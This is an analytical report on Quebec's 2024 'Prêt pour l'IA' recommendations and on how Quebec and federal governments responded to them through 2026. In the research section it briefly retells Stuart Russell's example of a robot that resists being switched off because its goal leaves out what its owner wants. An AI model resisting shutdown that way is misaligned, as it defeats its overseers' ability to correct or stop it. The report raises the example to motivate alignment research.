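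Schools and professions first needed to decide what people should know, so RC-13 would create a general list of AI skills and then versions for particular occupations. The existing lists were out of date. The one for nurses, adopted in 2016, did not contain the words "digital", "technology" or "AI", and the 2020 list for teachers had a section on digital tools but did not mention AI. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy also wanted a public guide to available courses (RC-15), because a student hoping to specialise in AI ethics, for example, had no easy way to learn where to start.

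Quebec also lacked people to do the teaching. It had about 330,000 workers in information technology in 2022, but only 2,200 worked directly in AI or closely related fields. Under RP-5, research centres such as Mila and IVADO could train instructors from professional orders, college technology centres and business support organisations. These instructors would then train thousands of workers in their own fields. In discussions reported in the Conseil de l’innovation du Québec's *Le cadre des investissements en recherche et dans le secteur privé*, researchers and administrators supported the idea and saw equipping the trainers as the first step in training researchers.

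This is a sensible way to spread scarce knowledge, but it may not reach the people RP-3 was meant to protect. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy note that adults who take training tend to be young, well educated or employed by large companies. More instructors would not give a 55-year-old in a small factory the time or money to attend a course. RC-14 comes closest to addressing this problem. It would make digital and AI skills an explicit aim of the government's adult education policy, which was already under revision, but it does not provide paid time or income support for learners.

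### Research, business and data

Under RP-6, the government would invest significantly in AI research, particularly into safety, social effects and the conditions for successful adoption. Safety research would include ways to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons or commit fraud. It would also address alignment, the problem of making a system's actions match what its designers really want. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy borrow an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot told to fetch coffee might resist being switched off, because it could not fetch the coffee if it were off. It would resist without being programmed to, because its goal left out something its owner cared about.

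They did not expect computer scientists to solve such problems alone. A designer may have to trade privacy against fairness, for instance, and specialists in law, ethics and psychology can help with that choice. Yet funding rules favoured projects within a single discipline. Participants in the Conseil's research workshop suggested more flexible programmes, lasting three to seven years, that would allow for more failure. They also wanted Quebec to measure the return on its research spending, including social benefits. RP-6 does not include such a measure or quantify "significantly".

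RP-7 concerns companies. Nearly 600 firms in Quebec sold AI products or services, and Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy saw an emerging market in tools that monitor AI systems, test their reliability or certify them. The government could widen an existing funding programme to cover projects that involve experts in law, ethics or psychology. This measure suits the framework law, because compulsory audits would create customers for auditing tools. It also requires officials to decide which projects count as "responsible", a term that participants in the research workshop complained nobody had defined precisely. RC-24 would partly address this problem by setting criteria for public research grants, business support and government purchases.

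Researchers and regulators also need computing power to build AI systems and examine those made by others, but a few technology giants have far more of it than universities or governments do. RP-8 would increase support for local providers such as Calcul Québec, which serves researchers. It would also have Quebec promote an international centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where countries share equipment that none could easily afford alone. Members could use the centre to test large language models or build systems for health and education. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy thought Quebec could host a branch, partly because its cold climate and hydroelectricity suit large computing facilities. Quebec could not create the centre alone, since it would cost billions of dollars, shared among the member governments.

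RP-9 would create a bank of Quebec cultural data in French and Indigenous languages. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy blame a shortage of such data for some of ChatGPT's mistakes. When a member of the Conseil's team asked about covers of "La complainte du phoque en Alaska", a song by the Quebec group Beau Dommage, ChatGPT invented versions by two singers and denied that the real one, by Félix Leclerc, existed. The model for the bank was the Nordic Pile, a Swedish collection of literature, newspapers, government information and other material for training language models. A Quebec equivalent could include books, songs, films and broadcasts.

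Such a bank would need the cooperation of the artists RC-9 was meant to protect. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy say that contributors should have clear rights and a proper reward, but they do not propose a rate or a licence. They also want Indigenous communities to be closely involved in the work on their languages.

RP-10 is broader and would establish a national strategy for sharing data among companies, researchers, public bodies and civil society. The government could offer tax relief or cheaper access to infrastructure in return for data, and encourage common formats so that different systems could use the data. Participants in the workshop on the state's use of AI disagreed about whether companies should have to share data with the government. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy chose incentives, which would cause less conflict but would let companies withhold their most valuable data. They also wanted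 strict data protection without "needless obstacles", and left the balance between the two to be worked out in the strategy.

### AI in the public service

The Quebec government had adopted a strategy for using AI in its own administration in 2021, earlier than most governments, but had started few projects. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy attribute this partly to a lack of start-up money. RP-11 would create a fund called "IA pour le Québec" for ministries, public agencies, state-owned companies and municipalities. It would give priority to bodies responsible for essential work such as health care, education and the fight against climate change. Some cities were already using AI on a small scale. Saint-Jean-sur-Richelieu, for example, used it to find potholes and cracks in its 650 kilometres of roads.

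The fund would need at least $100 million to $120 million a year. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy reached this figure by adjusting the US$3.3 billion in AI contracts that the American federal government awarded in 2022 for the exchange rate and Quebec's population. The figure estimates what Quebec would have to spend to match American federal spending per person, without assessing what Quebec's hospitals or schools needed or whether the American contracts were good value.

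"Prêt pour l'IA" called for the fund to start immediately, although its projects would have to comply with a framework law that did not yet exist. Temporary safeguards would apply until the law was in place. RC-22 would give Quebec its own versions of the federal directive on automated decisions and the federal questionnaire for assessing their risks. Under the federal directive, an AI system may make a final decision only if the effect is likely to be small, and the people concerned must know that the system played a part. Quebec's directive would cover every AI system in the administration, including chatbots, which the federal directive leaves out.

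Independent evaluators would examine high-impact systems before and after deployment, and the public would see the results. Suppliers could not use trade secrets or licence terms to block an examination. This is one of the report's strongest protections, because a public body that cannot inspect a product has to rely on the seller's claim that it works.

RC-21 would add a public register of AI systems in the administration. Each entry would describe a system's main characteristics, purpose, functions and effects. The ministry responsible for cybersecurity and digital technology had already begun to collect this information. A parent could find out, for example, that a school board used software to identify pupils at risk of dropping out. The register would not establish whether the software was accurate or fair, which is why the evaluations matter. It also would not cover private employers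 or shops.

Participants in the Conseil's workshop on the state also wanted citizens to be able to reach a human when an AI system gave them an unsatisfactory answer. RC-23 would involve citizens and civil servants in the design and evaluation of systems that affect them. The CSN supported stronger rules for the public service but wanted further talks with unions. In education, it worried about plagiarism and damage to the relationship between teachers and students.

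### Budgets, deadlines and responsible bodies

Of the nine measures, only RP-11 has a budget and none has a completion date. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy often suggest organisations that could help, but seldom make one clearly responsible.

| Measure | Budget | Timing | Bodies named or suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP-3: labour law and social policy | None | "Quickly" | CPMT, for the forum only |
| RP-4: AI in teaching | None | "As soon as possible" | No lead body |
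| RP-5: training of trainers | None | "Quickly" | Mila, IVADO and other research centres |
| RP-6: research | "Significant", no amount | None | No lead body |
| RP-7: tools for responsible AI | None | None | Economy ministry, through an existing programme |
| RP-8: computing power | Billions for the international centre, no Quebec share | None | Calcul Québec and other local providers |
| RP-9: cultural data bank | None | None | Bibliothèque et Archives nationales du Québec, the national library |
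| RP-10: data strategy | None | None | No lead body |
| RP-11: "IA pour le Québec" | At least $100–120 million a year | "Now" | No lead body |

The omission of dates was partly deliberate, because the steering committee proposed in RP-12 was supposed to set them. But nine measures then depended on a committee that the government had not yet agreed to create. The CPMT forum and the public register were among the easiest to start without the committee, because an existing body could run the forum and a ministry was already gathering information for the register.

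## How Quebec governments responded, 2024 to 2026

In 2023, Pierre Fitzgibbon left the next steps open until the consultation ended. When the Conseil published its report on 5 February 2024, two organisations described him as favourable to some form of control. The CSN agreed with him that Quebec needed a system of governance based on trust. A day later, the research consortium IVADO praised his efforts and welcomed "a commendable commitment" to regulating AI (*Prêt pour l'IA report*, 2024). Both accounts are second-hand, and supporting regulation falls short of promising to table a bill. IVADO also had a stake in the outcome, since two of its leaders had been co-leads and it expected to play an important part in carrying out the recommendations.

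The first concrete measures came from Éric Caire, the minister of cybersecurity and digital affairs. In the April 2023 announcement by the Cabinet du ministre de l'Économie, de l'Innovation et de l'Énergie, he had said that AI could be an essential tool for transforming government, provided it was properly governed. His reply to the report on 29 February 2024 dealt with the use of AI in government, and he presented what he called "concrete actions" in the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's *Le gouvernement du Québec en action pour une administration publique accessible* (2024).

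Caire required public bodies to declare every project, initiative or information asset intended to use AI, and to follow any recommendation or framework on AI that his ministry issued. He presented the declarations as a response to the Conseil's call for a public register (RC-21), but they went to the ministry, and he did not commit to publishing them. For example, a form on the website of La Financière agricole du Québec, the province's farm insurance and lending agency, asks for the project's name, a contact person and any number the project has in the government's system for managing information resources.

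Caire also introduced a centre of expertise in AI, analytics and automation, which would help ministries and agencies run projects and set standards for them. His stated goals were better and more efficient services, lower costs and a better experience for citizens. These are reasonable aims for a ministry that runs digital services, but they did not include independent evaluation (RC-22).

### Ten principles for public bodies

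On 27 June 2024 Caire signed an order adopting ten principles for the responsible use of AI. The text is in the Gazette officielle du Québec's *Arrêté numéro 2024-02 du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (2024). The principles cover:

- respect for people and the rule of law
- inclusion and equity
- reliability and robustness
- security
- efficiency, effectiveness and relevance
- sustainability
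- transparency
- explainability
- responsibility
- competence

They apply from the time a system is planned until it is withdrawn, and a public body's effort must be proportionate to the risks and expected benefits.

Each principle comes with an optional example of how a body could show that it complies. For transparency, it could display a symbol to tell users that an AI system generated the service they are receiving. For relevance, it could show in its business case that AI is essential to solving the problem, or at least improves a process. The example for explainability is more demanding. An agency could describe how a system's input would have to change to produce a different decision, which would help someone whose application it had refused.

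The order has more legal force than the voluntary Montréal Declaration. Caire issued it under section 21 of the act on the management of public bodies' information resources, which lets the minister set directions on principles and practices. Section 22.2 of the act provides for checks on whether public bodies follow those directions. But the order itself sets no fines and gives citizens no new way to complain or obtain compensation.

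A minister can issue such an order quickly because the National Assembly has already passed the act that authorizes it. The order binds only the bodies that the act covers. A framework law would need a vote in the Assembly, but it could impose duties and penalties on companies and individuals and set up a regulator with powers over the public and private sectors.

The principles affect private firms only when they sell to the state, because each public body must make sure that its suppliers and partners respect them. If a health authority bought software to detect signs of burnout in its staff, it would have to make sure that the developer followed the principles. A private insurer buying the same software would have no such obligation. Privacy, human rights and labour law would still apply to the insurer, with the gaps that the Conseil's experts had found.

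The arrangement also leaves one ministry both promoting AI in the public service and setting the rules for it. RP-2 would have given at least some of the rule-making to an independent authority.

### The key measures for 2024 to 2026

The government's next plan, *Mesures clés 2024-2026* (Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique, 2025), extends the public service strategy Quebec adopted in 2021. The ministry drew on the Conseil's recommendations, requests from public bodies and practice in other administrations. It reported that all the measures for 2021 to 2023 were complete or under way.

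Measure 7.1, on legislation, is the part of the plan closest to the Conseil's first recommendation. The ministry would continue to analyse how existing law applied to AI, taking account of the AI laws that other governments had recently passed. It would work on proposals to adapt Quebec's legislation only "if required" (*si requis*). The measure continued one from 2021 to 2023, so the legal study had begun before the Conseil delivered its report. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy had asked for work on a framework law to start without delay, but more than a year later the ministry was still studying whether Quebec needed new legislation.

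The plan is firmer about the state's own use of AI. Public bodies would have to clearly identify services that use AI and label any images, video or audio they produce with generative AI (8.1). The ministry also promised to propose a directive on who is responsible for AI and how public bodies may use it, particularly in automated decisions, along with a tool for assessing risks and effects (9.1). RC-22 had called for both, as well as independent evaluations with public results, which measure 9.1 leaves out.

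Another measure (6.1) would make AI easier for public bodies to buy. The government keeps a catalogue of cloud products from approved companies, and public bodies can contract with those companies without a public call for tenders. The ministry wanted more AI products in the catalogue. Buying through it could spare a small agency months of procedure for a modest trial. It also makes an independent assessment of the product more valuable, because no competing bidder will question the supplier's claims.

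The Conseil's collective reflection unintentionally led the ministry to postpone its planned consultation of citizens about the use of AI in government. In 2025, the ministry was still promising to hold it later. The Conseil's questionnaire was no substitute, because mostly specialists had answered it. People who rely heavily on public services, and who may have little interest in technology, had yet to be heard.

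### The labour ministry's consultation

Jean Boulet, the labour minister, opened a consultation on digital technology in workplaces on 8 November 2024, nine months after the report. According to the Ministère du Travail's *Le ministre du Travail lance une consultation* (2024), the consultation would run until April 2025 and help prepare changes to labour law. Unions, employers, research chairs and interest groups could take part. The ministry cited a 2022 figure from Statistics Canada, which found that 6.7 percent of the Quebec companies it surveyed used AI. That survey largely predates ChatGPT, so it was a poor guide to workplaces in late 2024.

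AI under labour law was one of the consultation's three themes. In its outline, the Ministère du Travail included the Labour Code and the acts on labour standards and workplace health and safety in the consultation's scope. The other two themes covered matters such as remote work, the right to disconnect and the status of digital platform workers. In *Consultation sur la transformation des milieux de travail par le numérique*, Hanin (2025), a professor of industrial relations at Université Laval, proposed making remote work an individual right, with a duty to disconnect, and asked for fairness and transparency in the use of AI in labour relations.

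This was a real start on the labour-law half of RP-3, but it is less clear whether it led to reform. Boulet tabled a labour bill on 24 April 2025. The Ministère du Travail's *Projet de loi 101* (2025) describes it as about twenty measures to keep parts of labour law effective, fair and coherent. The consultation was closing that month, so the bill can hardly have been its full result.

A letter from the employment ministry, released by the Gouvernement du Québec (2026), suggests that officials were still working on the effects of AI on jobs a year later. Someone had requested all the ministry's documents since 2023 on likely job losses and vulnerable occupations. In its reply of 20 April 2026, the ministry withheld one document because it concerned an unspecified decision still in progress, and another because officials had written it for the minister.

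The papers it did release include a discussion document from April 2023, updated in March 2024. The document ends with questions, and its glossary was written with ChatGPT, "out of pure curiosity". Officials had therefore taken up the subject before the Conseil received its mandate, so not all the later work on jobs was a response to the report.

### The law, the authority and the steering committee

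Web and news searches found no Quebec framework bill on AI by December 2026, though the National Assembly's list of bills would be the definitive check. The ministry's key measures, published well after the date the Conseil had suggested for the steering committee, provide for neither that committee nor an independent authority. But these measures cover only the public administration, and the Conseil's client was the economy ministry, so another ministry could have taken up either proposal.

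Existing regulators such as the AMF could regulate some uses of AI with the powers they already have, but rules for banks and insurers would not help tenants or job applicants. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (2024) lists an AMF official among the people consulted on governance.

The table compares the recommendations with the responses the ministries published.

| Recommendation | Response | What the Conseil had wanted beyond this |
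|---|---|---|
| RP-1: framework law | Further legal study, with proposals only if required | A law covering public bodies, companies and individuals |
| RP-2: independent authority | None in the key measures | A regulator outside the executive |
| RP-3: labour law and social policy | Consultation from November 2024 to April 2025 | A reworked safety net and early rules for sensitive sectors |
| RP-10: data strategy | Planned guidance on data quality and access in public bodies | Sharing with companies, researchers and civil society |
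| RP-11: "IA pour le Québec" fund | Expertise centre and a laboratory for testing AI | At least $100 million a year |
| RP-12: steering committee | None in the key measures | A committee within three months, with an action plan |
| RC-2: transparency | Planned duty to disclose AI in public services | The same principle for companies |
| RC-4: training of officials | Planned training strategy for public employees | Training for regulators' staff as well |
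| RC-10 to RC-12: environment | Planned tools to estimate the footprint of public projects | Research funding and international methods |
| RC-21: public register | Compulsory declarations to the ministry | Publication of each system's purpose and effects |
| RC-22: directive on AI in government | Planned directive and risk assessment tool | Independent evaluations with public results |

RP-4 to RP-9 concern education, research, business, computing power and cultural data, which are mostly the work of other ministries. The government continued to fund AI organisations. The Ministère de l'Économie, de l'Innovation et de l'Énergie's *Plus de 11 M$ pour soutenir l'intelligence artificielle québécoise* describes grants to several, including IVADO and Confiance IA, an industrial consortium that helps companies develop robust AI. The grants fit the aims of RP-6 and RP-7, but Quebec was already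 funding such organisations before the report, so the report may not have influenced them.

### AI in the public service by 2026

Caire's declarations listed at least 434 AI projects from 156 public bodies as of June 2026, according to *L'État québécois s'active sur le front de l'IA, soutient un haut fonctionnaire*, an August report by the news agency La Presse Canadienne, published in L'Écho de Laval. The projects included image processing, planning, prediction and help with decisions. Jonathan Kelly, the assistant deputy minister responsible for AI, told the agency that Quebec was "in action" on the technology.

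The total shows that interest had spread widely through the administration, but it counts every declared project equally, from a tool that summarises long documents to one that helps diagnose disease. The number of systems that affect people's rights and the number that had passed an independent evaluation would be more useful for judging the need for a law.

The government was more cautious about offering AI tools directly to the public. In 2024, it tested a generative AI chatbot for Québec.ca, its main website, and decided not to launch it. Kelly said the error rate was too high and the technology was not mature enough. The government instead gave priority to tools for its own employees, such as a conversational system that call-centre officials can use to help find answers to callers' questions. Kelly gave no date for opening such tools to citizens and said each ministry or agency would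 decide when to do so.

The chatbot decision counts in favour of the existing approach. Officials tested a product, found it unreliable and kept it from the public without needing a framework law. But citizens learned of the decision only in July 2026, through La Presse Canadienne. If the government had followed RC-22 and treated the chatbot as a high-impact system, the evaluation itself would have been public.

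The planned duty of disclosure seems to cover the call-centre tool. Measure 8.1 would require public bodies to identify services that use AI "in their process", and a caller to this service speaks to a human who may be reading out an answer that software has found. The ministry says separately that it will pay attention to systems used by staff, but it doesn't specify what callers would be told.

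### The failure of Bill C-27 and a new federal bill

The federal bill, C-27, was in trouble before the Conseil published its report. In an October 2023 letter, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) acknowledged concerns about the burden on small companies and offered to work on amendments to the part on AI. Andrew Clement, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, told the Commons industry committee on 31 January 2024 that the government should start again with a proper public consultation. Tech Newsday's *Proposed Canadian AI law is like a race car without an engine* (2024) reports that he compared the proposed act to a badly built racing car. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

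The federal bill's failure strengthens the argument that Quebec has a gap to fill. The Conseil's experts had designed their proposal around a federal act that would cover much of the private sector. Without that act, a Quebec law would be the only general AI law for many companies in the province. It would also cause less duplication, since BLG had warned of friction with bills under study elsewhere and one of those bills is now gone. But Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy wanted Quebec to align its rules with Ottawa's, and without a federal model to follow, Quebec would bear more of the burden of going first.

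Some witnesses in Ottawa doubted that Canada needed a general AI law. In testimony published by the House of Commons, one wanted legislators to examine existing law and adapt it case by case before tabling anything like the former federal act. The witness cited Quebec's duties on automated decisions as an example of rules already in force. Quebec's digital ministry was taking much the same approach in its legal study. The weakness of this approach is that the review can continue indefinitely unless someone sets a date for a decision.

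Another witness challenged Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy's argument that clear rules would help companies by winning public trust. On 1 June 2026, the witness told the industry committee that distrust caused by poor regulation was not correlated with adoption, since organisations worried about AI's reliability but deployed it anyway. The witness still favoured regulation and thought Canada could borrow from American state laws at little cost to companies that already had to obey them in their main market (Chambre des communes, 2026). If this is right, the case for a Quebec law rests more on protecting people than on speeding up adoption, and compliance may cost large suppliers less than they fear.

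Nine days later the federal government tabled Bill C-34, which would require companies behind AI chatbots to act responsibly, reduce the risk of harmful content and have procedures for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence. In L'Écho de Laval's *Un premier pas positif du gouvernement fédéral vers la réglementation de l'IA*, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada called the bill a first step whose effect would depend heavily on the details. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, thought Ottawa needed to go further.

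Bill C-34 weakens the case for separate Quebec rules on chatbot safety, because a federal standard could protect people across the country and spare companies a second set of duties. It does much less for people affected by other kinds of AI, such as a worker assessed by burnout software or an applicant ranked too low by an algorithm. Much of the Conseil's original argument would therefore still apply.

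### A new government in October 2026

The Parti Québécois formed a government after the autumn election. On 21 October Premier Paul St-Pierre Plamondon appointed Anne Nguyen, the new member for Prévost, as minister delegate for AI and digital affairs and minister responsible for the Laurentides region. CIME's *Anne Nguyen hérite de 2 ministères* (2026) adds that he had praised her AI expertise during the campaign and considered it a major asset at a time of technological change.

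Nguyen had become the Conseil's AI director in January 2024, the month it delivered the report. A former manager from the organisation that proposed the framework law is therefore in the cabinet, with direct responsibility for the subject. She joined the Conseil too late to have shaped the consultation, but her job there suggests that she knows the proposal well. It does not commit her to supporting the proposal, and CIME's account of her appointment includes no position on a framework law. Any bill would also need the approval of the rest of the cabinet.

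The Parti Québécois has also proposed an expert committee on AI. It could do the work that the Conseil intended for its steering committee if the government gave it a deadline and asked it to prepare legislation. If its mandate were only to study AI in general, it would probably repeat much of the work that 250 experts did in 2023. By early December 2026, Nguyen had been in office for about six weeks, too short a time to treat the lack of a bill as a refusal.

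### Sirois after the report

Sirois welcomed Caire's first measures in a quotation for the minister's press release in February 2024. He praised Caire's leadership and called the report an important milestone and the measures another step in the "responsible and ambitious" development of AI. He did not mention the framework law or point out that a declaration to a ministry fell short of a public register. Criticism was unlikely in a minister's press release, particularly from the head of a body that depends on the government for its budget.

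On 1 December 2026 he spoke to 98.5 Montréal for seven minutes about competitiveness. He had been touring Chaudière-Appalaches, Bas-Saint-Laurent and Gaspésie, and gave examples of companies that used creativity, robots and automation to increase exports, productivity and jobs. The station's summary does not mention AI legislation, but the interview was about how companies innovate, so the omission reveals little about his opinion of the law.

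Neither statement shows whether Sirois still argues for a framework law or has changed his mind. In his preface to the report, he did not explicitly call for a law, but he urged readers to carry out the recommendations, the first of which was to adopt one.
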